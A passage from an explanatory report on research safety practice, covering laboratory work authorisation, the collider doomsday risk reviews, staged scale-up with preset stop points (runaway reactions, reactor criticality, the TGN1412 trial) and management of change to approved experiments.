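2. Analyse the hazards: identify and categorise what could cause harm.
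3. Set controls: agree which standards apply, put protections in place and fix the limits of safe operation.
4. Work within the controls: confirm that everything is ready, then start.
5. Feed back: find out whether the controls were adequate and improve the next plan.

The effort at each step depends on the hazard, so a simple task might need a few lines and a dangerous one a long analysis.

The department makes line managers, the people who direct the work, responsible for its safety. This makes sense because they have the authority to stop the work and can't treat safety as another office's job. But they also want the results, so any independent judgement has to come from someone else.

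### How Berkeley Lab authorises work

Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, requires one authorisation for the work and another for each person doing it. The rule explicitly covers unusual and short-term work, so researchers need both even for an experiment they will run only once.

The researcher in charge, called the activity lead, describes the work in the Activity Manager program and selects its hazards from a menu. The laboratory's safety division has already rated each hazard from 1 to 3, and the highest rating among the selected hazards determines who must approve the activity.

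| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Common laboratory chemicals in a fume hood | Common corrosives, driving a forklift | Toxic gas, live electrical work |
| Activity lead | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Project lead | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Safety division's specialists | Not required | Not required | Must agree first |
| Division safety coordinator | Receives notice | Receives notice, or approves if the division wants this | Approves |
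| Division director or a substitute | Not required | Not required | Approves |

For level 3 work, a safety liaison and specialists in the relevant hazards read the plan, edit it with the activity lead and may inspect the room. If the lead changes the plan after this review, it returns to the development stage. Managers who reject a plan must give a reason.

The second authorisation concerns the worker's training and skill. The activity lead decides whether each person may work only under supervision, unsupervised but with someone else present, or alone. For level 3 work, the person's own supervisor must also agree.

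This system lets low-hazard work start quickly, but sometimes nobody except the author has read the plan. This can happen with level 1 plans, and in some divisions with level 2 plans, because the activity lead's approval is automatic and the activity lead can also be the project lead. Jefferson Lab, another national laboratory, varies the detail of its plans with the risk but always has a team from several disciplines write or review the description of the work.

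Berkeley Lab's menu is also less helpful for new hazards. If a hazard isn't listed, the lead is supposed to ask the safety staff, but the lead can do that only after noticing the hazard. Because the worst single hazard sets the level, two moderate hazards that are dangerous in combination still count as moderate. A laboratory could reduce both problems by having a second person review any step that nobody there has done before. Biosafety committees do something similar when they require approval for unfamiliar agents.

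### Two colliders and the end of the world

A division director can reasonably approve an experiment with toxic gas, but it is much less clear who could approve one that might destroy the Earth.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had to consider possible hazards in 1999, shortly before it started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Replying to a magazine reader's question, the physicist Frank Wilczek had dismissed the black hole scenario but mentioned another disaster that he considered "not plausible". His reply set off a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report (*The Black Hole Case*, Johnson, 2009).

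Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possibilities:

- The collisions could create a black hole that swallows ordinary matter.
- They could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light.
- They could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which might convert every nucleus it touched into more of the same.

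The physicists calculated that gravity in the collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak to matter, which ruled out black holes. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four unlikely things were true: strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, the lumps carried a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought these theoretical arguments were enough, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

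### The argument from cosmic rays

That evidence came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. If high-energy collisions could destroy a world, cosmic rays should have done so already. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC.

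CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used the same argument for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the two main detectors. They calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy had struck the Earth, as many collisions as in about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

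The main objection is that the two kinds of collision leave their products moving at different speeds. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be almost at rest and could stay inside the Earth. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products keep moving forward. A neutral black hole made this way could pass straight through the Earth, and a strangelet might break up before it slowed down. The survival of the Earth and Moon after so many cosmic-ray collisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

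Physicists repaired the argument for black holes by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compact remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Ellis and colleagues explain that a black hole able to grow dangerously fast in the Earth would have destroyed such stars long ago, yet astronomers still observe them. In the remaining theoretical scenarios, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years.

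Dar, De Rújula and Heinz considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and can leave slow-moving products. Any dangerous strangelets among these products would end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how many such strangelets there can be. But Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in this argument. A strangelet might live long enough to do damage at RHIC and still decay before it reached a star. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) identifies several more loopholes, though none affects the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

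A repaired argument also covers only the energies it was made for. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, had to redo the black hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

Another objection is that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made this point in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* and used the ages of planets to calculate a limit on how often such catastrophes happen without this bias, although *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the result. The objection is weaker against the white dwarf argument, since people can safely observe a distant star exploding.

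### What an outside reader caught

The most embarrassing errors in the RHIC reviews were in how they described risk, more than in their particle physics. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found that the first version of the Brookhaven report described a "comfortable margin of error" when the evidence allowed a chance of up to about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth.

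Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk of a catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year periods, so if the risk were at that upper limit, a catastrophe would probably happen within that time. Kent also multiplied the ten-year limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

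These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero. In response to his criticism, the Brookhaven authors removed the reassuring comments and declined to say what risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had already authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

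Nobody had decided in advance how much risk would be too much. The nearest precedent came from the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made up the number. Kent took British radiation rules, which limit some risks of killing a handful of people to one in a million per year, and scaled them to the world population. This gave a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, far below what the cosmic-ray evidence alone could guarantee for RHIC.

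Kent wanted institutions to agree on such limits beforehand and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC reviewers himself, and four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked for CERN, which had commissioned it. Avoiding insiders completely would have been hard, because few other people understand strangelets. But Kent caught the mistakes about risk by checking what the numbers implied. A panel of specialists could therefore include one outsider to check the reasoning about risk, and let someone else decide how much risk is acceptable.

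### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this kind of worry into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total risk must also include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

Total risk = (risk if the analysis is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the report is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

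| Risk in the report | Chance of a flaw | Risk given a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

Making the report's estimate a thousand times smaller hardly changes the total risk, but making the argument ten times more reliable cuts it by about 90%. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a tiny estimate alone. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It would be hard to defend that much confidence in any argument.

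The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

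The formula is a rule of probability, so the disagreement is about what numbers to put in it. The risk given a flaw is the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody really knew it for the LHC, but they thought it would be bold to assume less than 0.15% without an argument. But Jaffe and colleagues had already pointed out that finding a hole in the cosmic-ray evidence removes a reason for reassurance without making a dangerous strangelet any more likely. The risk given a flaw could therefore be far below 1 in 1,000, and the formula can't show that either collider was dangerous.

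Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. They also praise the black hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for using several arguments, so that if an earlier one fails, a later one still offers protection. Ellis and colleagues added a way to test their own reasoning about strangelets, for which the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough.

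Ord and colleagues developed the formula for global catastrophes, but it can also matter for an ordinary new experiment, where the analysis is much more likely to be flawed. Suppose a chemist estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that the analysis is wrong and, if it is, a 1 in 10 chance of injury. The total chance of injury is then about 6 in 1,000, six times the chemist's estimate.

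### What review costs

At Berkeley Lab, the safety liaison works with the activity lead to set a deadline for each review of level 3 work, based on the planned start and the complexity of the work. A straightforward plan can therefore get through review quickly, but a researcher with an unusual plan may not know how long to allow.

In August 2026, the Department of Energy moved to reduce procedure at its laboratories. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) cites three decades of outside complaints about unnecessary complexity and promises scientists more time for research, but does not estimate how many hours they will save. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that about 58 directives were revised or cancelled, 34 of which were in the laboratory's contract. Berkeley Lab is now revising its own policies to match, so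 its approval process may change. The safety cycle seems likely to remain, since Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* still lists the order on integrated safety management alongside changes made in August 2026.

A laboratory can check whether its reviews are worth the time by recording how long each one takes and what the reviewers change. The rejection rate alone could mislead, because reviewers who never reject a plan may be approving plans with little scrutiny, or they may be fixing problems before the final decision, as Berkeley Lab's specialists can. The number of plans changed to add a control or reduce a quantity would be more informative.

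Reviewers often know less about a new experiment than the applicant does, so they may ask for precautions that don't fit, and applicants may learn to write whatever gets approved. It helps if the applicant and a hazard specialist work on the plan together, because the applicant can explain the chemistry and the specialist can explain the hazard. But this makes the specialist less independent, so the most dangerous work benefits from another reader who took no part in writing the plan. ALERT used outside specialists this way when it reviewed Texas Tech's explosives work.

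People may treat approval as a guarantee, which is the least visible drawback of review. In the chemist's example, suppose a reviewer catches half of all flaws. The chance of a remaining flaw falls to 1 in 40, and the total risk falls from about 6 in 1,000 to 3.5 in 1,000. If the chemist then becomes less careful because the plan has passed review, and the chance of injury given a flaw doubles to 1 in 5, the total risk returns to about 6 in 1,000.

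## Scaling up in steps with stop points set in advance

Reviewers can judge a plan only on what is known before the work begins, and for a new experiment that may be very little. Scaling up in steps lets researchers learn the rest while keeping the risk small. They begin at a size where even the worst outcome would be tolerable, measure what happens, and use the measurements to predict the results of the next step. They continue beyond that step only if its results match the prediction.

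That last condition is easy to skip. "Nothing went wrong" is a weaker result than "the mixture warmed by 4 °C, as we calculated", because a laboratory can avoid an accident by luck.

Before starting, the researchers need to make four decisions:

- Step size: how much larger each run may be than the one before.
- Monitored quantity: what they will measure to tell whether the work is approaching danger.
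- Stop point: the reading or event at which work halts.
- Restart: who may decide that work can continue, and on what evidence.

A chemist might, for example, triple the batch size at each step and record the peak temperature. If the peak differed from the prediction by more than 5 °C in either direction, the chemist would stop and resume only with the supervisor's agreement. A batch that stays too cool is also a reason to stop, because it means the chemist has misunderstood the reaction.

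### Why a larger batch runs hotter

Many reactions give off heat throughout the mixture, but the heat escapes mainly through the surface of the vessel. If a chemist makes 100 times as much in a vessel of the same shape, the mixture produces 100 times as much heat, but the vessel has only about 21.5 times as much surface. The surface per litre therefore falls by a factor of about 4.6, the cube root of 100.

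Suppose the small batch settled at 2 °C above its cooling bath. If nothing else changed, the large batch would have to be about 9 °C above the bath to lose heat as fast as it produced it. But reactions speed up as they warm, many roughly doubling in speed with every 10 °C, so the large batch would produce more heat than this calculation assumes. Its heat loss might never catch up, which chemists call a runaway reaction.

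The worst case is a batch that loses no heat at all. Its temperature then goes up by the adiabatic temperature rise:

Adiabatic temperature rise = (heat of reaction × concentration) ÷ (density × heat capacity)

If a reaction releases 100 kJ per mole at a concentration of 1 mole per litre, and the solvent stores 1.8 kJ per litre for each degree, the temperature rises by 100 ÷ 1.8, or about 56 °C. In water, which stores about 4.2 kJ per litre for each degree, the rise would be only about 24 °C. Doubling the concentration would double either figure.

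The adiabatic temperature rise is the same in a test tube and a 100-litre reactor because it does not depend on batch size. But the test tube loses most of its heat during the reaction, so a student who sees it warm by 3 °C has learned little about how hot the reactor could get.

### Turning heat measurements into limits

Before scaling up a reaction, chemists can use a reaction calorimeter to measure how much heat the mixture gives off as it reacts. They can also use differential scanning calorimetry, which warms a few milligrams of material and shows when it begins to release heat by decomposing.

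From these measurements, chemists calculate how hot a batch could get if the cooling failed. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines this maximum temperature as the one reached through the heat of the intended reaction alone, assuming that someone immediately stops adding ingredients. Suppose the reaction above runs at 60 °C, and calorimetry shows that the mixture must stay below 100 °C to avoid decomposing. If the chemist adds everything at once and the cooling fails, the mixture could reach 116 °C and decompose.

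The chemist could instead add one ingredient slowly, so that most of it reacts as it goes in. If the mixture never contains more than half of the total unreacted, a cooling failure would heat it to about 88 °C. Halving the concentration would have the same effect. The 100 °C limit therefore determines how fast the chemist can add the ingredient, or how concentrated the mixture can be.

The chemist should also stop adding an ingredient if the mixture gives off less heat than predicted, because the ingredient may be building up unreacted. Many people would take the low heat as a sign that it is safe to continue.

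A further calculation gives the time from a cooling failure to the fastest point of the runaway, which is roughly how long people have to act. Mettler Toledo, which makes calorimeters, refers to a widely used table that rates severity by the adiabatic temperature rise and probability by this time. The company acknowledges that no direct quantitative relationship underlies the ratings, but they start from measurements, unlike those in most laboratory risk matrices.

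However, results from small samples can be misleading. In slides on scaling up hazardous reactions, Zogg (2025) asks whether a few milligrams represent the bulk material, especially when the mixture contains volatile liquids or suspended solids. The sample may mix differently in the tiny crucible than in a flask, the crucible's surface may speed up the reaction, and the test gives no information about pressure or gas.

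### The 2014 explosion at the University of Minnesota

On 17 June 2014, a reaction exploded in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Minnesota and injured a fifth-year graduate student. He was making trimethylsilyl azide, whose ingredients and by-products can explode. *More details on the University of Minnesota explosion and response* (Kemsley, 2014) reports that the student's research group had run the reaction at least ten times before.

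The group had changed the solvent because the thick mixture tended to clump. William Tolman, who chaired the department, said they hadn't considered that the new solvent might be wet or might itself react. The group had also roughly doubled the published scale, to make about 200 grams, according to its letter reprinted in *A safety letter on TMS azide* (Chemjobber, 2014). During the final stage, the magnetic stirrer stopped and solids settled in the flask. The mixture detonated when the student reached into the fume hood to adjust the apparatus. He wore no protective equipment and suffered burns, glass wounds and an injured eardrum.

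Nobody knows the exact cause. The investigators' two main candidates were an explosive acid, which could have formed if water got in, and overheating of the solids. If the solids overheated, a calorimetry test on a few milligrams might well have missed the hazard, because the crucible isn't stirred and the test therefore can't reproduce a stirrer failure.

Doubling a batch only slightly reduces its ability to shed heat, since the surface per litre falls by about a fifth. The group's bigger mistake was probably treating the published procedures as an established safe scale, when they already used quantities that could wreck a fume hood. Tolman told Kemsley that no laboratory in his department had equipment that would make 200 grams safe, and he set a limit of 5 grams. In their preliminary findings, which UC San Diego's *Trimethylsilyl Azide* reproduces, the investigators traced the accident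 mainly to poor hazard evaluation. Researchers sometimes failed to compare the energy a reaction could release with what the apparatus and hood could withstand.

The University of Minnesota's *Dangers of* (2021), a safety alert about the accident, advises laboratories to consider upper limits for each class of reactive material, with extra review for anything larger. It also advises researchers to pause and consult colleagues when something unexpected happens, such as a stirring problem. Researchers also need a safe way to stop, which for a mixture that might detonate means being able to cut the heat without reaching into the hood.

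### Starting a nuclear reactor

Reactor operators have a better warning signal than chemists usually do. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction just sustains itself, which is normal for a running reactor. Reaching criticality sooner than expected is dangerous, so operators predict the critical point again after every step.

The prediction relies on a neutron source, which supplies neutrons to the fuel at a steady rate. Below the critical point, each source neutron starts a chain of fissions that dies out, and the chains get longer as the reactor approaches critical. If each generation of neutrons is 90% as large as the last, one source neutron leads to 10 in total. At 99% it leads to 100. The count rises steeply near the end, which makes it hard to extrapolate. But 1 divided by the count falls, often in nearly a straight line, and reaches zero at the critical point.

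*Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), from a Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which operators withdraw a neutron-absorbing control rod two inches at a time. The first three columns below are from the handbook. The last shows where a straight line through the two latest readings would reach zero.

| Rod withdrawn | Counts per second | First count ÷ current count | Predicted critical point |
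|---|---|---|---|
| 0 inches | 50 | 1.000 | None yet |
| 2 inches | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 inches |
| 4 inches | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 inches |
| 6 inches | 86 | 0.581 | 13.0 inches |
| 8 inches | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 inches |
| 10 inches | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 inches |
| 12 inches | 500 | 0.100 | 13.3 inches |

The first prediction, 22 inches, is far too high, which is the dangerous direction. Operators who trusted it and went halfway there would have pulled the rod out to 12 inches in one move, about an inch short of critical. The predictions don't justify much confidence until the third or fourth reading, when they agree. Early steps should therefore be small even when the predicted critical point seems far away.

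Later steps can follow a rule, such as going halfway to the predicted critical point each time. Sandia (2012), which contains data from a training course at Sandia National Laboratories, lists the predicted critical amount of fuel after each addition and the point halfway there. With 1,022 fuel rods loaded, the prediction from one detector's readings was about 1,056, so the halfway point was 1,039. That was the next loading, and the one after it was 1,047, again halfway. The prediction had by then moved to about 1,059, which put the next halfway point at 1,053, but the next reading is for 1,055 rods, a slightly longer step. Readings from a second detector, which guards against a faulty instrument, gave nearly the same predictions throughout.

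Operators also need to wait after each step before reading the neutron count. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, another part of the handbook, explains that the neutron population usually settles within one or two minutes of each step but takes longer near critical. Operators who read the count too early would get a low number and predict that the critical point is further away than it is. The handbook also warns that without an installed source, a fresh reactor may have too few neutrons for the instruments to detect during the approach, so operators could see nothing even if they took small steps.

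A calculation doesn't replace scaling up in steps with preset stop points. *Approach to Critical* (2004) calls it a mistake to proceed blindly to a calculated target and assume that the automatic control system will intervene if the calculation is wrong.

### The TGN1412 drug trial

The first step matters more in a drug trial than in a reactor experiment, as doctors in London found on 13 March 2006, because a dose can't be taken back the way a control rod can be pushed back in.

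TGN1412 was an antibody that strongly activated immune cells called T cells. Its developers hoped it could treat autoimmune diseases and a type of leukaemia. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the trial began at a 500th of that dose, 0.1 mg per kilogram (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). Six healthy young men received it, and all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes, according to Suntharalingam and Panoskaltsis (2006), who treated them. Their organs began to fail and they needed intensive care. All survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a later review, notes that some had permanent injuries.

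A 500-fold margin helps only if monkeys and people respond similarly. Monkeys' T cells turned out to differ from human ones in how they carry the antibody's target. Tests on human blood cells had also failed to predict the men's reaction. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* attributes this to T cells circulating in the blood, which don't respond to the antibody without recent contact with other cells in the tissues. The monkeys had released small amounts of the signalling molecules involved in the men's reaction, and Attarwala lists this among the signs that should have prompted more caution.

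The staff also dosed the men in quick succession, 10 minutes apart according to one man who received a placebo. Attarwala reports that the staff gave the sixth volunteer the drug even though the first was already showing adverse effects. Every reaction began within 90 minutes, so a two-hour wait after the first man would have spared the other five.

Researchers later gave the antibody, renamed TAB08, to healthy volunteers at very low doses. They saw signs of the effect they wanted and went on to trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. This suggests that the original starting dose was the main error. The evidence would be weaker if TAB08 were a modified antibody, as *In or out of control* describes it, but *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* treats it as TGN1412 under a new name.

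### European rules for first doses

The British government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. Its interim advice on trials of this type was to give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after a 2016 incident in a French trial.

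The revision, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), asks a trial's sponsor to settle all four decisions in the protocol, before anyone receives the drug:

| Decision | What the guideline asks for |
|---|---|
| Starting dose | For healthy volunteers, normally below the dose expected to have a drug effect, with extra safety factors for a novel substance |
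| Step size | A stated maximum increase from one group to the next, with smaller steps where effects rise steeply |
| Monitored quantity | Symptoms, vital signs, laboratory tests and the amount of drug in the body |
| Stop point | For healthy volunteers, at least one serious reaction in one person, or severe reactions in two people in the same group |
| Restart | Allowed within conditions set in the protocol; otherwise the sponsor must submit a substantial amendment |

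Sponsors can now base the starting dose on the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, instead of the highest dose that animals tolerated. This is safer when it is uncertain whether the animals are a good guide. Sponsors also set a maximum exposure and compare it with the highest level measured in any one person, because an average could hide someone who clears the drug slowly.

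In each new group, one person normally receives the drug first, sometimes alongside one who receives a placebo. The staff watch them and review the data before dosing anyone else. If a dose triggers a rule against going higher, the researchers can try a lower dose but cannot repeat the same one.

Some of the rules are deliberately weighted towards caution. A protocol can allow for a longer review between doses if new data make one necessary, but shortening the review always requires a substantial amendment. A reaction counts towards a stop if the drug is at least "possibly" the cause, so some trials will stop because of reactions the drug didn't cause. This delays the trial, but the researchers can restart it if the protocol anticipated the situation. The protocol must name the members of any committee that makes these decisions, and the sponsor should consider including experts from outside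 the study. The committee must put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves on.

### What uneventful steps prove

Giving TGN1412 to one person first would have revealed the danger, because everyone who received the drug reacted. This precaution would be much less useful for a reaction that affects one person in ten, since the first volunteer would have a 90% chance of not reacting.

The same arithmetic applies to any run of trials without an accident. If the chance of an accident in each trial is p, the chance of ten trials in a row without one is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. So if someone strikes a powder ten times and it never ignites, they can be 95% confident only that the true ignition rate is below about 26%.

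| Uneventful trials | Highest rate still consistent with them, at 95% confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | The first volunteer in a group |
| 6 | 39% | A whole group of six |
| 10 | 26% | The Minnesota group's earlier runs, if there were exactly ten |
| 43 | 7% | The patients in an early hepatitis drug trial |

Nobody in Minnesota seems to have done this calculation. Tolman said that the group had become complacent after several runs without incident. Ten runs would have been weak evidence of safety even if they had been identical, and the group had used other solvents in some of them. Each change of solvent or scale starts a new series with fewer runs to judge from.

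Better evidence comes from measuring something that changes before the accident happens. A chemist learns very little from ten readings of "no ignition", but the reactor operators could locate the critical point to within a fraction of an inch after four or five readings, because the quantity they measured kept changing and they had a theory that predicted where it was heading.

### When steps give no warning

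Some dangers have no such number. A sensitive explosive either goes off or doesn't, and a blow just below the threshold may leave no measurable trace. Experimenters can take very small steps and still not know how close they are to setting it off.

Delayed harm is also hard to catch. In the 1990s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and none showed signs of liver damage when first examined. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and the researchers took all the patients off the drug. Attarwala reports that seven patients still developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

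The stop point worked as intended, since one bad reaction ended the dosing, but the drug had already done the harm. The 43 uneventful cases covered only four weeks of treatment, so they were no evidence that thirteen weeks would be safe. Hepatitis-infected woodchucks later given the drug also seemed well at eight weeks and began to sicken from the twelfth. The European guideline addresses delayed harm by requiring researchers to review all earlier groups again before each dose increase. If the minimum follow-up is 48 hours and someone falls ill on the seventh day, the next decision can take that into account, but the review cannot catch harm that appears after the trial ends.

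Severity can also rise with quantity while the chance of an accident stays the same. Suppose a powder has a 1% chance of igniting each time someone scrapes it, whatever the amount. A laboratory might accept that risk for 50 milligrams behind a shield. At 5 grams the chance is still 1%, but an ignition could release 100 times as much energy, and a long record of uneventful small runs would not reflect that increase. The Texas Tech students' 10-gram batch was this kind of step.

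For such materials, the worst case has to set the limit on scale, and a record of safe runs doesn't justify raising it. In *Explosive synthesis scaleup question*, Tilak (2021) told a mailing list of chemical safety specialists that going from 100 milligrams to 5 grams of an explosive was not prudent. The Minnesota group's letter recommends reducing the scale until the laboratory could contain a detonation. If researchers need more than that, they can make several small batches and keep them apart, or use a facility built for explosions.

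### Why people should choose the stop point beforehand

Someone who sets a limit of 80 °C a week before an experiment, with nothing at stake, is a better judge of when to stop than the same person looking at 81 °C with the reaction almost finished. By then, they have put time into the experiment and want the result. Warning signs are usually ambiguous, so they can nearly always find an innocent explanation, and the next step looks small compared with the ones already taken.

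A limit chosen in advance also lets others see when someone has crossed it. Raising the limit may be reasonable, but someone then has to approve the change.

Little systematic evidence exists on how often researchers override such limits, so the case for them relies partly on single accidents. UC Santa Barbara's *Azide Explosion* describes a researcher who tried to help a colleague by making a large batch of a related explosive compound, alone and at night. The colleague's PI had supplied a detailed procedure, with a written instruction that nobody carry it out unless the PI was present. The researcher worked for a different PI, had no training in the procedure and didn't follow its precautions, which included using a blast shield and adding the ingredients slowly. The researcher may never have seen the instruction, since the PI had given it to the colleague.

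The Santa Barbara case differs from the TGN1412 trial in London, where the staff apparently had no adequate waiting period to override and a rule would probably have helped. Santa Barbara had a rule, but it failed because it depended on the right person reading it. A lock on the cupboard that held a key ingredient would have been harder to miss.

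## Managing changes to an approved experiment

Researchers often change an experiment after approval. A hazard assessment covers only the experiment it describes, so if a chemist later switches solvents or moves to another room, the reviewers who signed the form have not approved the changed experiment.

Management of change means checking a planned change against the existing hazard assessment before making it. American chemical plants have had to do this by law since the early 1990s, but university laboratories had little guidance on it until 2015.

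### The rule for chemical plants

OSHA's process safety rule applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. For flammable liquids the threshold is generally 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg), far more than most research laboratories keep. The text is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, part of the government's online copy of federal regulations. Before changing the chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, an employer must consider:

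- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to the operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also train the affected workers before the process restarts and update the written procedures.

Duration is on the list because temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, according to OSHA's guidance, and tend to become permanent if nobody sets a time limit. In a laboratory, for example, someone might fit a piece of tubing while waiting for the right part, and it might still be there a year later.

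The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant can therefore replace a worn pump without a review if the new pump meets the same specification. In a laboratory, whether a new bottle of the same solvent qualifies depends on what the specification includes. If it gives only the solvent's name, solvent containing water qualifies, even for a reaction in which water could form an explosive acid, as investigators suspected it did in Minnesota.

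Plants must also write down safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure and flow. Operators can adjust the process within these limits but need approval to go outside them. For a minor, well-understood change, a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough. A complex design change may need a new hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

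### What laboratories had instead

In 2011 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no guidelines or best practices for managing changes to approved experiments in laboratories. At Texas Tech, nobody had approved the 10-gram batch, and students could also vary the temperature without asking. The system worked only if students correctly judged when they needed advice.

The board found a model in the Department of Energy's explosives manual, which requires contractors to request any exemption from a safety requirement in writing. An experienced engineer reviews the request, and any approval must include plans for dealing with the new risks.

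The National Research Council rightly argued that experiments change constantly, so evaluating modifications is part of a laboratory's everyday work. But this doesn't help a student decide which modifications to take to a supervisor.

The American Chemical Society's 2015 guide is more practical. It lists 16 kinds of change to watch for and advises laboratories to set thresholds and make clear who can authorise work beyond them. Some thresholds come from regulations, such as those on new X-ray equipment. Others, such as the limit on how much of an explosive a group can make, depend on the group's expertise.

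### Changes that people notice and changes they miss

Many changes on the society's list are hard to overlook because someone has to decide to make them. These include using a different solvent, adding a functional group to the starting material, scaling up, buying equipment, trying a new technique and moving to another room. People may still misjudge how these changes affect the hazard.

Other changes happen without anyone deciding to alter the experiment, or look like ordinary housekeeping. The last column below suggests ways to catch them.

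| Change | Why people miss it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A reagent gets older or picks up a contaminant | The label still has the same name | An opening date and a discard date on the bottle |
| Someone joins, or an experienced person leaves | The written procedure stays the same | A list of people approved for the task |
| The room becomes warmer or more humid | It happens gradually | A reading in the notebook before each run |
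| The work creates new waste or needs more cleaning | People think of the experiment as finished | A waste step in the assessment |
| Someone uses equipment in a way its maker didn't intend | The equipment itself is familiar | An outsider watching a run |
| A usual item is out of stock | The substitute looks close enough | A rule that substitutes need screening |
| A worker is tired or stressed | Nobody thinks of this as part of the experiment | A colleague who feels able to ask |

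Ageing reagents can be a serious hazard because some common solvents slowly form explosive peroxides in storage. In *Laboratory Chemical Management Case Study from the University of Calgary*, Gaulin reports that the university's safety team published a peer-reviewed case study on managing such time-sensitive chemicals.

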